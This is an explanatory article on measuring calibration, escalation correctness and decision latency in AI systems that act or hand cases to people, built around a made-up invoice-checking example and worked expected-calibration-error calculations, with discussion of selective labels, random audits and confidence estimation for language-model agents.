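# Measuring Calibration, Escalation and Decision Latency in AI Decision-Support Systems

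## Systems that act or escalate, and what is measured about them

An AI decision-support system takes in a case, such as an invoice, a loan application or a reported comment, and produces a decision about it. Some systems only advise a person, who makes the final decision. Others *act* on some cases, which means they carry out their own decisions without human review, and *escalate* the rest to a person or, in some designs, to a stronger model. Whether a system acts or escalates usually depends on its *confidence*, the probability it states, from 0 to 1, that it is correct on that case.

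For every case, the system chooses what to decide and whether to let that decision stand. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is the usual first measure of a classifier, but it is not enough here because it covers only the first choice.

### The path of a single case

Whatever the application, a case goes through much the same steps:

1. An input arrives, say a loan application with the applicant's credit score.
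2. The system reaches a decision, for instance to approve.
3. It attaches a confidence to the decision, for instance 0.83.
4. It compares the confidence with a *threshold*, the level below which it escalates.
5. At or above the threshold it acts. Below the threshold, a person receives the case.
6. The case ends with a final outcome, which is either the system's decision or the person's.

The preprint *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes language-model agents in these terms, with a threshold that depends on how bad a wrong action is compared with an escalation. It tests eight models on public records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, Wikipedia comments and films.

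In a conventional pipeline, an engineer writes the escalation threshold into the code, but when a language model makes the choice, there may be no written threshold, and a tester has to infer one from the model's behaviour. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this in two turns. The model first made a prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. Each case came with a note on how often a simple decision tree was right about cases of that type. The researchers compared cases with different figures in the note to estimate the accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini. For Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning that on the fitted line the model would escalate more than half of its cases even at a stated accuracy of 100%.

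An older literature on such systems uses "rejecting" a case to mean what this field now calls escalating it. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey that literature in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* and distinguish two reasons for a hand-off. A case may be ambiguous, meaning that the available information does not settle the answer, as when an invoice could match either of two purchase orders. It may also be novel, meaning that it looks unlike anything in the training data, as when a new supplier uses an unfamiliar layout. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on a confidence threshold, because many common classifiers learn only to tell the classes apart, and their confidence does not measure how unusual an input is. A strange invoice can therefore pass the threshold with a confidence of 0.95.

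Real hand-offs are often less tidy than the six steps. Google built Duplex, its telephone-booking system, to signal a human operator when it could not finish a task. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Shivam (2026) cites 2019 figures showing that roughly a quarter of Duplex calls started with a human voice, and that 15% of the calls the AI started later needed a person. These figures imply that the AI handled about 64% of calls alone.

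Meta tried a similar arrangement in September 2026 with Muse, a personal AI agent that telephones businesses for its users. Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, reported for Reuters that Meta had given half of its employees a version of Muse that could hand a request to a trained contractor, who then placed the call. A Meta vice president wrote that human callers raised the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. She gave no figure for the AI alone, saying only that its rate was lower. She also said that Meta had "rolled back this feature" for now because testing had begun without proper disclosure. In November Meta opened AI calling to paying subscribers. According to Infobae's *El asistente de IA de Meta ya hace llamadas a negocios* (2026), the announcement did not specify whether people still back up the calls.

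To judge Muse's hand-offs to human callers, an outsider would need to know how many calls it passed on, which ones, and how the calls it kept turned out. A success rate for the human callers would be of little help. Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI*, relaying an investigation by 404 Media, reported that it was unclear even how often the hand-offs happened.

### A worked example: 1,000 invoices

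In this made-up example, a company uses an AI system to check incoming invoices. For each invoice, the system decides whether to approve or refuse payment and attaches a confidence to the decision. The company tests the system on 1,000 past invoices for which auditors have established the right answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, the confidence takes only five values.

| Confidence | Invoices | Correct decisions | Share correct |
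|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.65 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| All (mean 0.82) | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |

The checker's accuracy is 78% and its mean confidence is 82%. The *signed gap* is mean confidence minus accuracy, here +4 percentage points. A positive gap means the system is overconfident on average, and a negative gap means it is underconfident.

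Suppose the company sets the threshold at 0.80. The checker then acts on the 600 invoices with confidence 0.85 or 0.95 and escalates the other 400. Its *coverage*, the share of cases on which it acts, is 60%. Of those 600 decisions, 80 are wrong, so the *accepted-set error*, the error rate among the cases on which it acts, is 13.3%. With a threshold of 0.90, coverage falls to 40% and the accepted-set error to 10%. With no threshold, the checker acts on everything and gets 22% wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues treat the trade-off between coverage and error as the central difficulty of the field, since a system can always lower its error rate by acting on fewer cases.

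The checker's accuracy is 78% in all three arrangements, but the outcomes differ. If a clerk decides every escalated invoice correctly, which is an optimistic assumption, the company gets 780 correct outcomes with no threshold, 920 with a threshold of 0.80, which sends the clerk 400 invoices, and 960 with a threshold of 0.90, which sends the clerk 600. Systems with the same accuracy can also differ in how useful their confidence scores are. Suppose a rival checker was right on the same 780 invoices but gave every invoice a confidence of 0.82. It would have the same accuracy and mean confidence, but no threshold could make it useful, because it would act on all the invoices or on none.

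### Calibration, correct escalation and latency

Testers therefore measure three further things. *Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of decisions at that confidence that are correct. If a system gives 100 decisions a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. In the invoice data, 380 of the 400 decisions at 0.95 should have been correct, but only 360 were.

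Escalation correctness is whether the system hands off the right cases. A *missed escalation* is a case the system acted on but should have escalated, and an *unnecessary escalation* is one it escalated but should have handled itself. Both definitions need a standard for "should". The simplest is hindsight, which judges each choice against the audited answer. By that standard, the invoice checker with its threshold at 0.80 misses 80 escalations and makes 260 unnecessary ones, since its decision was already right for 260 of the 400 invoices it sent to the clerk. This standard is harsh, because no system has the audited answer when it has to choose.

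*Decision latency* is the time from a case's arrival to its final decision, including any wait for a person. That wait can easily be longer than all of the software's processing time. Shivam recounts how TechCrunch asked Perplexity's shopping agent, which had human checkers behind it, to buy toothpaste. One attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and another took eight hours to succeed. Time and correctness should be recorded together, because an average of the two times would hide the fact that only the longer attempt succeeded.

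The evidence so far suggests that good calibration does not guarantee good escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated when it had no note to go on. Of 304 combinations of model and test condition, 201 (66%) were overconfident, yet overconfidence did not predict how readily a model acted. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on nearly every condition and acted freely, with an implicit threshold of 56%. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, but still escalated most of the time. Someone who had measured only the calibration of these two models would have guessed wrongly about how one of them behaved. These self-estimates are inferred from behaviour, however, and asking a model to state its confidence as a number might give different results.

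### What calibration is not

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formal definition. Write Ŷ for the system's decision, Y for the correct answer and P̂ for the confidence. Calibration is perfect if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

A system is calibrated if, among all cases with confidence p, a share p of its decisions is correct. Calibration differs from accuracy because p need not be high. A checker that is right on 60 of 100 invoices and gives each a confidence of 0.60 has perfect calibration but mediocre accuracy. Another that is right on 90 of the 100 and gives each a confidence of 0.99 is more accurate but overconfident by 9 percentage points.

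In real networks, a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an image classifier designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on a standard set of images. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) shows a model with 83.4% accuracy that is clearly better calibrated than one with 83.8%, because of the loss function used in training.

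Calibration also differs from *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence values are. If the invoice checker gave every invoice a confidence of 0.78 and was right on 78% of them, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help in choosing which invoices to send to the clerk. If it instead halved each of its original confidences, the order of the invoices would not change, so its discrimination would stay the same. But its mean confidence would drop to 0.41 against an accuracy of 78%, and with the threshold still at 0.80 it would escalate every invoice. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* makes the same distinction in statistical terms, stating that calibration errors leave out "refinement", a property closely related to discrimination.

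How much the numerical confidence values matter depends on where the threshold comes from. If the company moved the threshold for the halved confidences to 0.40, the checker would act on the same 600 invoices as before. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that an accurate ranking of cases is often sufficient for rejection. This is true when someone tunes the threshold on test data from the same system, but not when the threshold comes from a cost calculation or when a clerk reads "0.95" on the screen as a 95% chance that the checker is right.

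The original invoice data also show a weakness in discrimination. Decisions at 0.55 and at 0.65 are both correct 60% of the time, so the company cannot use the difference between those two levels to judge which decisions are more likely to be correct.

### Where the measures come from

The reject option began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading smudged or badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Later authors usually cite his second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the modern form of the rule,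 which rejects a case when the probability of its most likely class falls below a fixed threshold. If the penalty for an error is set at one, the threshold is one minus the penalty for a rejection.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain can only be checked over many such days, about 70% of which should have rain. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published a score for probability forecasts in 1950, and statisticians later developed the reliability diagram, which plots how often events occurred against their forecast probability.

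In 2015, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced a single-number measure of calibration to machine learning. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of cases, weighted by bin size. Guo and colleagues made it their main measure in 2017. They reported that deeper and wider networks tended to have a higher ECE even as their classification error fell, though they did not claim to have shown the cause. The result was surprising because work from 2005 had found neural networks typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Later researchers confirmed parts of the result, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined the question with newer families of models. ECE is now used well beyond computer science. *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, a study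 of clinical coding, introduces it as a common metric in practice.

The two histories meet in the problem of obtaining confidence scores. Chow's analysis took the scores as given, but Hendrickx and colleagues point out that in practice someone has to derive them from the model. Guo and colleagues wanted calibrated confidence partly so that an automated diagnosis system could pass control to doctors when its confidence was low. At a threshold of 0.80, the invoice checker acts on 600 invoices. If its confidences were exact probabilities, about 50 of those decisions would be wrong, but 80 are.

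## Computing expected calibration error step by step

To compute expected calibration error, a tester needs the system's confidence in each decision and a judgement of whether that decision was correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most current benchmarks for language models already provide both. These inputs are harder to get for systems in use, because a language model produces several numbers that could serve as its confidence, and often nobody has checked whether the decisions it carried out were right. The tester has to resolve both problems before doing the calculation, which is short.

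### Choosing the confidence

A conventional classifier gives every possible label a probability, and its confidence is normally the highest of them. If the invoice checker gives "approve" a probability of 0.30, it refuses payment with a confidence of 0.70. Obtaining the confidence takes no extra computation, because the classifier already calculates it to reach the decision.

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each one. For a one-word answer such as "approve", that probability can serve as the confidence. For a longer answer, testers combine the token probabilities and usually adjust for length, because multiplying them gives a smaller result for longer answers. Users and downstream programs often receive only the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant tends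 to worsen calibration, even when it improves accuracy.

Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect for five open language models on four public question-answering datasets, a total of 20 settings. They kept each answer fixed and read its probability after different prompts. The average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers by confidence also changed. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. A tester should therefore read token probabilities under the prompt that the system uses in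 practice, and should not expect a threshold tuned under one prompt to work under another.

The alternative is to ask the model for a number. Stated confidence is available for almost any model and task, and it is what a user or another program sees. However, many models give high numbers whatever the case. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 preprint, describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. In Kim and Kang's data, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, against about 0.31 for token confidence. It ranked answers better than token confidence measured after the bare question, but worse than token confidence measured after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 settings, changing the prompt reversed which of the two had the lower ECE. The models had at most 72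 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

Some systems use one model to rate another's decisions, and stated confidence looks even weaker in that setting. When Kim and Kang gave models ready-made answers to rate, the models assigned correct reference answers only 0.056 more confidence on average than plausible wrong answers to the same questions.

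*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to combine the two approaches. The model starts writing its confidence as "0.", and the method then reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so an 8 stands for 0.85. If the model assigns 60% to 8 and 40% to 9, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

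A tester who sees only text can also run the system several times on the same case and count how often the answers agree. If the invoice checker approves an invoice in eight runs out of ten, its confidence is 0.8. Kim and Kang cite a 2024 study that found such agreement better than stated confidence. But ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and they take longer unless run in parallel. Ten runs also measure confidence only in steps of 0.1, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.

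Self-consistency, the usual name for this method, can refer to more than one calculation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* takes four runs by default and finds the majority answer, but then averages the confidence the model stated in the majority runs. If three of four runs approve an invoice and state confidences of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.96, the share that agree is 0.75 and the average stated confidence is 0.92. With the threshold at 0.80, the checker would escalate the invoice if it used the share, but approve it if it used the average.

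#### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. A more elaborate invoice checker, for example, might look up the purchase order, compare it with the delivery note and then query the supplier's record. Multiplying the confidences for the steps can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, even if each one is perfectly calibrated, because they don't determine how the steps' failures are related. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a coin in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the same fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the step confidences are still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but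 the task never succeeds.

The tester needs one estimate for the whole task to compare with the final outcome. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) writes the target for coding agents as ĉ ≈ P(y = 1 | τ), where ĉ is the estimate, τ is the full record of the agent's steps, and y is 1 if the task succeeded.

Simply asking an agent how likely it is to succeed gives poor estimates. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. They asked for estimates before, during and after the work. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than those made in a standard review afterwards, even though the agent had less information at that point. The difference was not always statistically significant. Prompting the agent to look for bugs in its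 work gave the best calibration.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, instead trained a separate estimator, a simple statistical model fitted to tasks with known outcomes. It uses 48 features computed from the token probabilities across all of an agent's steps, such as how those probabilities change from one step to the next. The paper compares the estimator's ECE with that of simpler signals on three public question sets: SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, and GPQA and HLE, which contain difficult expert questions.

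| Source of confidence | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 | 0.424 | 0.686 |
| Token probabilities, all steps | 0.110 | 0.414 | 0.685 |
| Trained estimator | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |

The trained estimator's lead is easy to overstate, partly because it was the only one of the four methods trained on labelled outcomes. On HLE, where its ECE was lowest, its AUROC was only 0.644, compared with 0.614 for stated confidence. It had learned roughly how often the agent succeeds on such questions, but it was not much better than stated confidence at predicting which attempts would succeed.

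Two other 2026 preprints use different methods. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains the agent itself, rewarding confidence that matches the final outcome. This cut the agent's ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 in a simulated environment. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* needs no training data. It splits the claim "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims, estimates a confidence for each from the record of a single run, and combines the estimates.

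Any of these methods should have to beat a crude baseline. Lin and colleagues predicted whether an agent would succeed using only the number of steps it had taken so far. On 300 public questions, this prediction had an ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.125 for the agent's stated estimate, though the sample was too small to establish the difference. When they repeated the test with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the step count clearly beat the stated estimate on Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome.

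When a system escalates cases by comparing a confidence score with a threshold, the tester should compute ECE for that score, because good calibration in a different score would not improve the escalations. If the designers have not yet chosen a score, they can compute ECE for each candidate on the same cases.

### Finding the true answers

The worked example uses audited answers for all 1,000 invoices, which a company's ordinary records would not include. With the threshold at 0.80, a clerk decides the 400 escalated invoices, and those decisions can serve as true answers if the log also records what the checker would have decided. The log has no true answers for the other 600 because nobody reviews them.

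In other fields, different cases lack a known answer. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody finds out what a defendant would have done on release if the judge keeps the defendant in custody. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known answer. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies that found it in diagnostic testing, hiring, credit, content moderation and financial auditing, the last of which is close to the invoice example.

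Calibration measured only on cases with known answers can be badly wrong. On the clerk's 400 invoices, the checker's mean confidence is 0.675 and its accuracy is 65%, a signed gap of +0.025. On the 600 invoices where it acted, its mean confidence is 0.917 and its accuracy is 86.7%, a signed gap of +0.05. If the company measured only the clerk's invoices, it would underestimate the overconfidence in the unreviewed decisions by half.

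Complaints are a poor substitute for a review because suppliers have less reason to protest when the company pays an invoice it should have refused than when it wrongly refuses one. Suppose complaints reveal 30 of the checker's 80 mistakes, and the company counts every other decision as correct. The checker's apparent accuracy on those 600 invoices rises to 95%, above its mean confidence of 0.917, so it now looks underconfident. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns of the same error in legal compliance, where a company may have to show that its system reaches an appropriate level of accuracy.

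De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard statistical corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include every relevant variable. A strict threshold can cause this. Many of these corrections give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but no invoice with a confidence of 0.95 reaches the clerk, so the company has no labelled invoices at that level to reweight.

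#### Random audits

The remedy is to check some of the unreviewed decisions at random. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this while the system is running. An expert reviews every case below the threshold and spot-checks each of the others with a small fixed probability. The method divides each error found by the probability that its case would be reviewed, so an error below the threshold counts once and an error found by a one-in-ten spot check counts ten times.

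In the invoice example, a one-in-ten spot check would cover about 60 of the 600 invoices and find about 8 mistakes, which count as 80 after weighting. The clerk finds another 140 among the escalated invoices, which brings the estimate to 220, the true total. Without the weights, the company would count 148 mistakes in 460 reviewed invoices and estimate the error rate at 32% instead of 22%.

Computing ECE requires the accuracy at each confidence level. The log already records the confidence for every invoice and the number of invoices at each level, so the company only needs the audit for the share of correct decisions. If every invoice at a level is equally likely to be audited, the company can use the unweighted share among the audited invoices. If it audits large payments more often than small ones, it has to weight the audited invoices to correct for the difference.

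Fewer spot checks save labour but make the estimate less certain. One more or one fewer mistake among 60 spot checks changes the estimate by 10. Gibbs and colleagues also use their reviews to correct the confidence scores as the system runs, and they prove a bound on the remaining calibration error. The part of the bound that allows for unreviewed cases doubles when the spot-check rate halves.

An audit can also go wrong if it samples the wrong records or shows the auditor too much. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a preprint on AI-made labels in economics, criticises the common practice of checking only the records that the AI has flagged, because this never finds the ones it missed. If the company audited only refused invoices, it would never discover a wrongly approved one. The preprint also says that the person establishing the truth should not see the outcome under study. In its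 example, a reader who can see the salary in a job advertisement may tend to label well-paid jobs as remote. Similarly, an invoice auditor should not see the checker's decision or its confidence.

#### Trial runs

A company can also collect answers for every case by running the system without letting it act. The checker decides each invoice and records its confidence, but a clerk makes the real decision on all 1,000 without seeing the checker's. The threshold therefore doesn't affect which invoices have answers. If an agent's confidence controls when it stops or asks for help, it also controls which situations the tester observes. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend a similar approach for agents, switching that control off during the evaluation, or else correcting for the selection.

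The system saves no work during a trial run. A trial run is also easier for invoices than for agents. Whether an invoice is payable does not depend on who checks it, but the later steps of an agent's task only happen if the agent continues to them, which in a live setting means letting it act.

#### How good the answers are

Clerks and auditors can mislabel outcomes, as can the models that now often replace them in research. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether an agent's answers were correct and found that it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. A judge that errs on 5% to 10% of cases could shift measured accuracy by a similar amount, which is more than their estimator's ECE of 0.031 on HLE.

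Even a tester who makes no mistakes has to decide what counts as correct. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. When they required an exact match, accuracy fell by an average of 0.106 across the 15 settings they compared. Average stated confidence was already above accuracy in all 15, so the stricter rule made the models look more overconfident, although their answers and stated confidences had not changed.

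### The calculation

With a confidence and a true answer for each case, the rest is arithmetic:

1. Divide the cases into bins by confidence, for example 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on.
2. In each bin, compute the mean confidence and the share of correct decisions.
3. Subtract one from the other and drop the sign.
4. Multiply the result by the bin's share of all cases.
5. Add up the results.

As a formula, with N cases in total and nₘ cases in bin m,

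ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|,

where accₘ is the share of correct decisions in the bin and confₘ is the mean confidence there. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the first letter as "estimated". The true calibration error is an expectation over all the cases the system could meet, and the formula only estimates it from a sample. With a small sample the estimate can be well above zero even for a perfectly calibrated system, as the next section explains.

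For the invoice checker, bins of width 0.1 put each of the five confidence levels in a bin of its own.

| Bin | Invoices | Mean confidence | Share correct | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
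| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.78 | +0.04 | 0.050 |

Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in every bin, so the ECE is 0.05. The signed gap is 0.04 because the lowest bin's underconfidence offsets part of the overconfidence in the others.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each of these bins as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct decisions on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. The system was overconfident in bins below the line, where it was right less often than its confidence implied, and underconfident in bins above it. One sentence in Wang's survey reverses the two.

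The invoice checker's first point, at a confidence of 0.55, is slightly above the diagonal. The second, at 0.65, is at the same height, which puts it slightly below the diagonal. The later points rise parallel to the diagonal and stay 0.05 below it. The flat stretch between the first two points is the weakness in discrimination noted in the previous section, which is not visible in the ECE of 0.05.

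A plain diagram shows a bin of 10 cases as prominently as a bin of 400. Lin and colleagues draw larger markers for larger bins, and a bar chart of the counts underneath would work equally well.

### When ECE equals the signed gap

The two summary numbers, ECE and the signed gap, are closely related. For each case i, let pᵢ be the confidence, and let yᵢ be 1 if the decision was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Write dₘ for the mean confidence minus the accuracy in bin m. Multiplying by the number of cases in the bin turns the averages back into sums:

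nₘ × dₘ = the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ) over the cases in bin m.

Every case is in exactly one bin. Adding up all the bins and dividing by N therefore gives the mean of pᵢ minus the mean of yᵢ, which is the signed gap:

Σₘ (nₘ / N) × dₘ = signed gap.

This holds for any choice of bins. ECE is the same sum with |dₘ| in place of dₘ. It equals the signed gap if no bin is underconfident, because every dₘ is then zero or positive, and the signed gap with its sign reversed if no bin is overconfident. If some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, ECE is larger than the absolute value of the signed gap, because positive and negative terms cancel in the signed gap but not in ECE.

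The signed gap does not depend on the bins, so every binning in which all bins err in the same direction gives the same ECE. Merging two overconfident bins produces another overconfident bin, so if the system is overconfident at every level of confidence, any grouping of those levels gives the same ECE.

In the invoice data, the checker is overconfident by 0.05 at every level except 0.55. If the company leaves out the 100 invoices at 0.55, ECE and the signed gap are both 0.05 however it groups the levels. If it includes them, the grouping matters. A bin that holds the levels 0.55 and 0.65 has a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 60%, because the underconfidence at 0.55 cancels the overconfidence at 0.65. The bin therefore contributes nothing to ECE, which falls from 0.05 to 0.04 even though the checker is still miscalibrated at both levels.

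*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the true calibration error splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. For the invoice checker, these are 0.045 and 0.005. Their sum is the ECE, and their difference is the signed gap.

If ECE and the absolute signed gap match, no bin's gap has the opposite sign to the overall gap, so the signed gap alone describes the size and direction of the error. The Laya study, covered later with methods for correcting confidence, is a measured example.

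ECE without the signed gap can mislead. In Kim and Kang's experiment, token confidence had almost the same average ECE under both prompts, 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt. Yet it was on average too low in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. Lowering every confidence score would therefore improve calibration after the original prompt but worsen it after the bare question.

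### Variants of the measure

The bins in the invoice example have *equal width*. Roelofs and colleagues described 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice in 2022, and Kim and Kang use 10. Either number gives the invoice checker an ECE of 0.05. The main alternative is *equal-count* bins, sometimes called adaptive bins, which each hold the same number of cases. They avoid nearly empty bins when most confidence scores are close to 1. Five equal-count bins for the invoices would hold 200 each, so the confidence levels 0.55 and 0.65 would share a bin. The ECE would be 0.04 if the mistakes at 0.95 were split about evenly between the last two bins.

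*Maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any bin. *Root-mean-square calibration error* squares each gap, takes the weighted average and then the square root:

RMS error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accₘ − confₘ)² ).

Squaring gives large gaps more influence. Roelofs and colleagues use this version in their experiments because extremely poor confidence scores tend to do more harm in practice. For the same bins, it is at least as large as ECE and at most as large as the maximum error. For the invoice checker, all three are 0.05 because every gap is the same size. A checker perfectly calibrated on 900 invoices and overconfident by 0.50 on the remaining 100 would also have an ECE of 0.05, but its root-mean-square error would be 0.16 and its maximum error 0.50. A drawback of the maximum error is that a single bin with very few cases can determine it.

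*Classwise calibration error* measures calibration separately for each label. The tester bins the cases by the probability the system gave that label, compares that probability with how often the label was right, and averages the results over the labels. This can reveal errors that ordinary ECE misses. Suppose that half of the 400 invoices at 0.95 are approvals, all of them correct, and the other half are refusals, of which 80% are correct. Together they are 90% correct, a gap of 0.05. But the approvals are underconfident by 0.05 and the refusals are overconfident by 0.15, so the classwise error for these invoices is 0.10. One refusal in five is wrong, which matters to a company that worries about offending its suppliers.

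### Which cases to include

ECE is usually computed on all the test cases, but a system that escalates gives the tester other choices. The invoice checker with its threshold at 0.80 gives these results:

| Invoices | Number | ECE | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.05 | +0.04 |
| Acted on (0.85 and 0.95) | 600 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Escalated (0.55 to 0.75) | 400 | 0.05 | +0.025 |
| Nearest the threshold (0.75 and 0.85) | 400 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

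The figures for the accepted cases matter most to the people affected by the decisions, because no person reviews those cases. Multiplying the signed gap by the number of cases gives the number of errors beyond those expected. Here that is 0.05 × 600 = 30 (80 errors instead of the expected 50). This result applies to only one threshold, because changing the threshold changes which cases are accepted.

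The cases near the threshold show whether the escalation rule can rely on the confidence. The checker would act on an invoice at 0.95 whether its real chance of being right is 95% or 90%, but at 0.75 or 0.85, an error of 0.10 can put the invoice on the wrong side of the threshold.

The ECE column is the same throughout because the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same size at every score in the example. Suppose another checker has the same confidence scores and is perfectly calibrated at 0.55, 0.65 and 0.95, but is right on 87.5% of the invoices at 0.75 and 72.5% of those at 0.85. Its ECE on all invoices is again 0.05, and its signed gap is zero. Its ECE is about 0.04 on the accepted invoices, slightly better than the original checker's, but 0.125 near the threshold. This checker escalates the 200 invoices at 0.75 and acts on the 200 at 0.85, although it is right more often on the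 first group. If it escalated the second group and acted on the first, the clerk would have the same amount of work, and 45 mistakes would go through instead of 75.

For agents, the estimates should also be divided by how far the task has progressed. Lin and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, estimate its chance of success at every step of 300 tasks. The ECE over all steps was 0.125, but the agent was underconfident in the early steps, with a signed gap of −0.096, and overconfident in the late steps, with a gap of 0.286. Early and late estimates fell into the same bins, where their errors partly cancelled. With a single threshold for asking for help, the agent would tend to ask too readily early in a task and not readily enough later. The late figures come from relatively few tasks, because two thirds of the tasks took exactly three steps, but the shift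 from underconfidence to overconfidence appeared in all 5,000 resamplings of the data.

Each division leaves fewer cases per group, which makes the ECE less reliable. Lin and colleagues note that the signed gap needs far fewer cases than a binned ECE, so it is often the better figure for small groups.

### What a report must state

An ECE without details is hard to interpret and impossible to reproduce. Kim and Kang end their study with a checklist for comparing stated and token confidence, and much of it applies to any calibration test. For a system that acts or escalates, a report should give:

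- the source of the confidence, including the full prompt, the way of combining token probabilities, or the number of repeated runs;
- the rule for counting a decision as correct, who or what applied it, and how often that judge agrees with experts;
- the cases included, the threshold in force when the tester collected them, and the probability of an audit for cases on which the system acted;
- the number of cases, the number and type of bins, and the variant of the error;
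- the signed gap, along with a table of the count, mean confidence and accuracy in each bin;
- a measure of discrimination such as AUROC;
- an interval that shows the sampling error.

The table of bins is the most useful item because readers can use it to recompute the ECE, the signed gap and the maximum error, and to see what happens when neighbouring bins merge.

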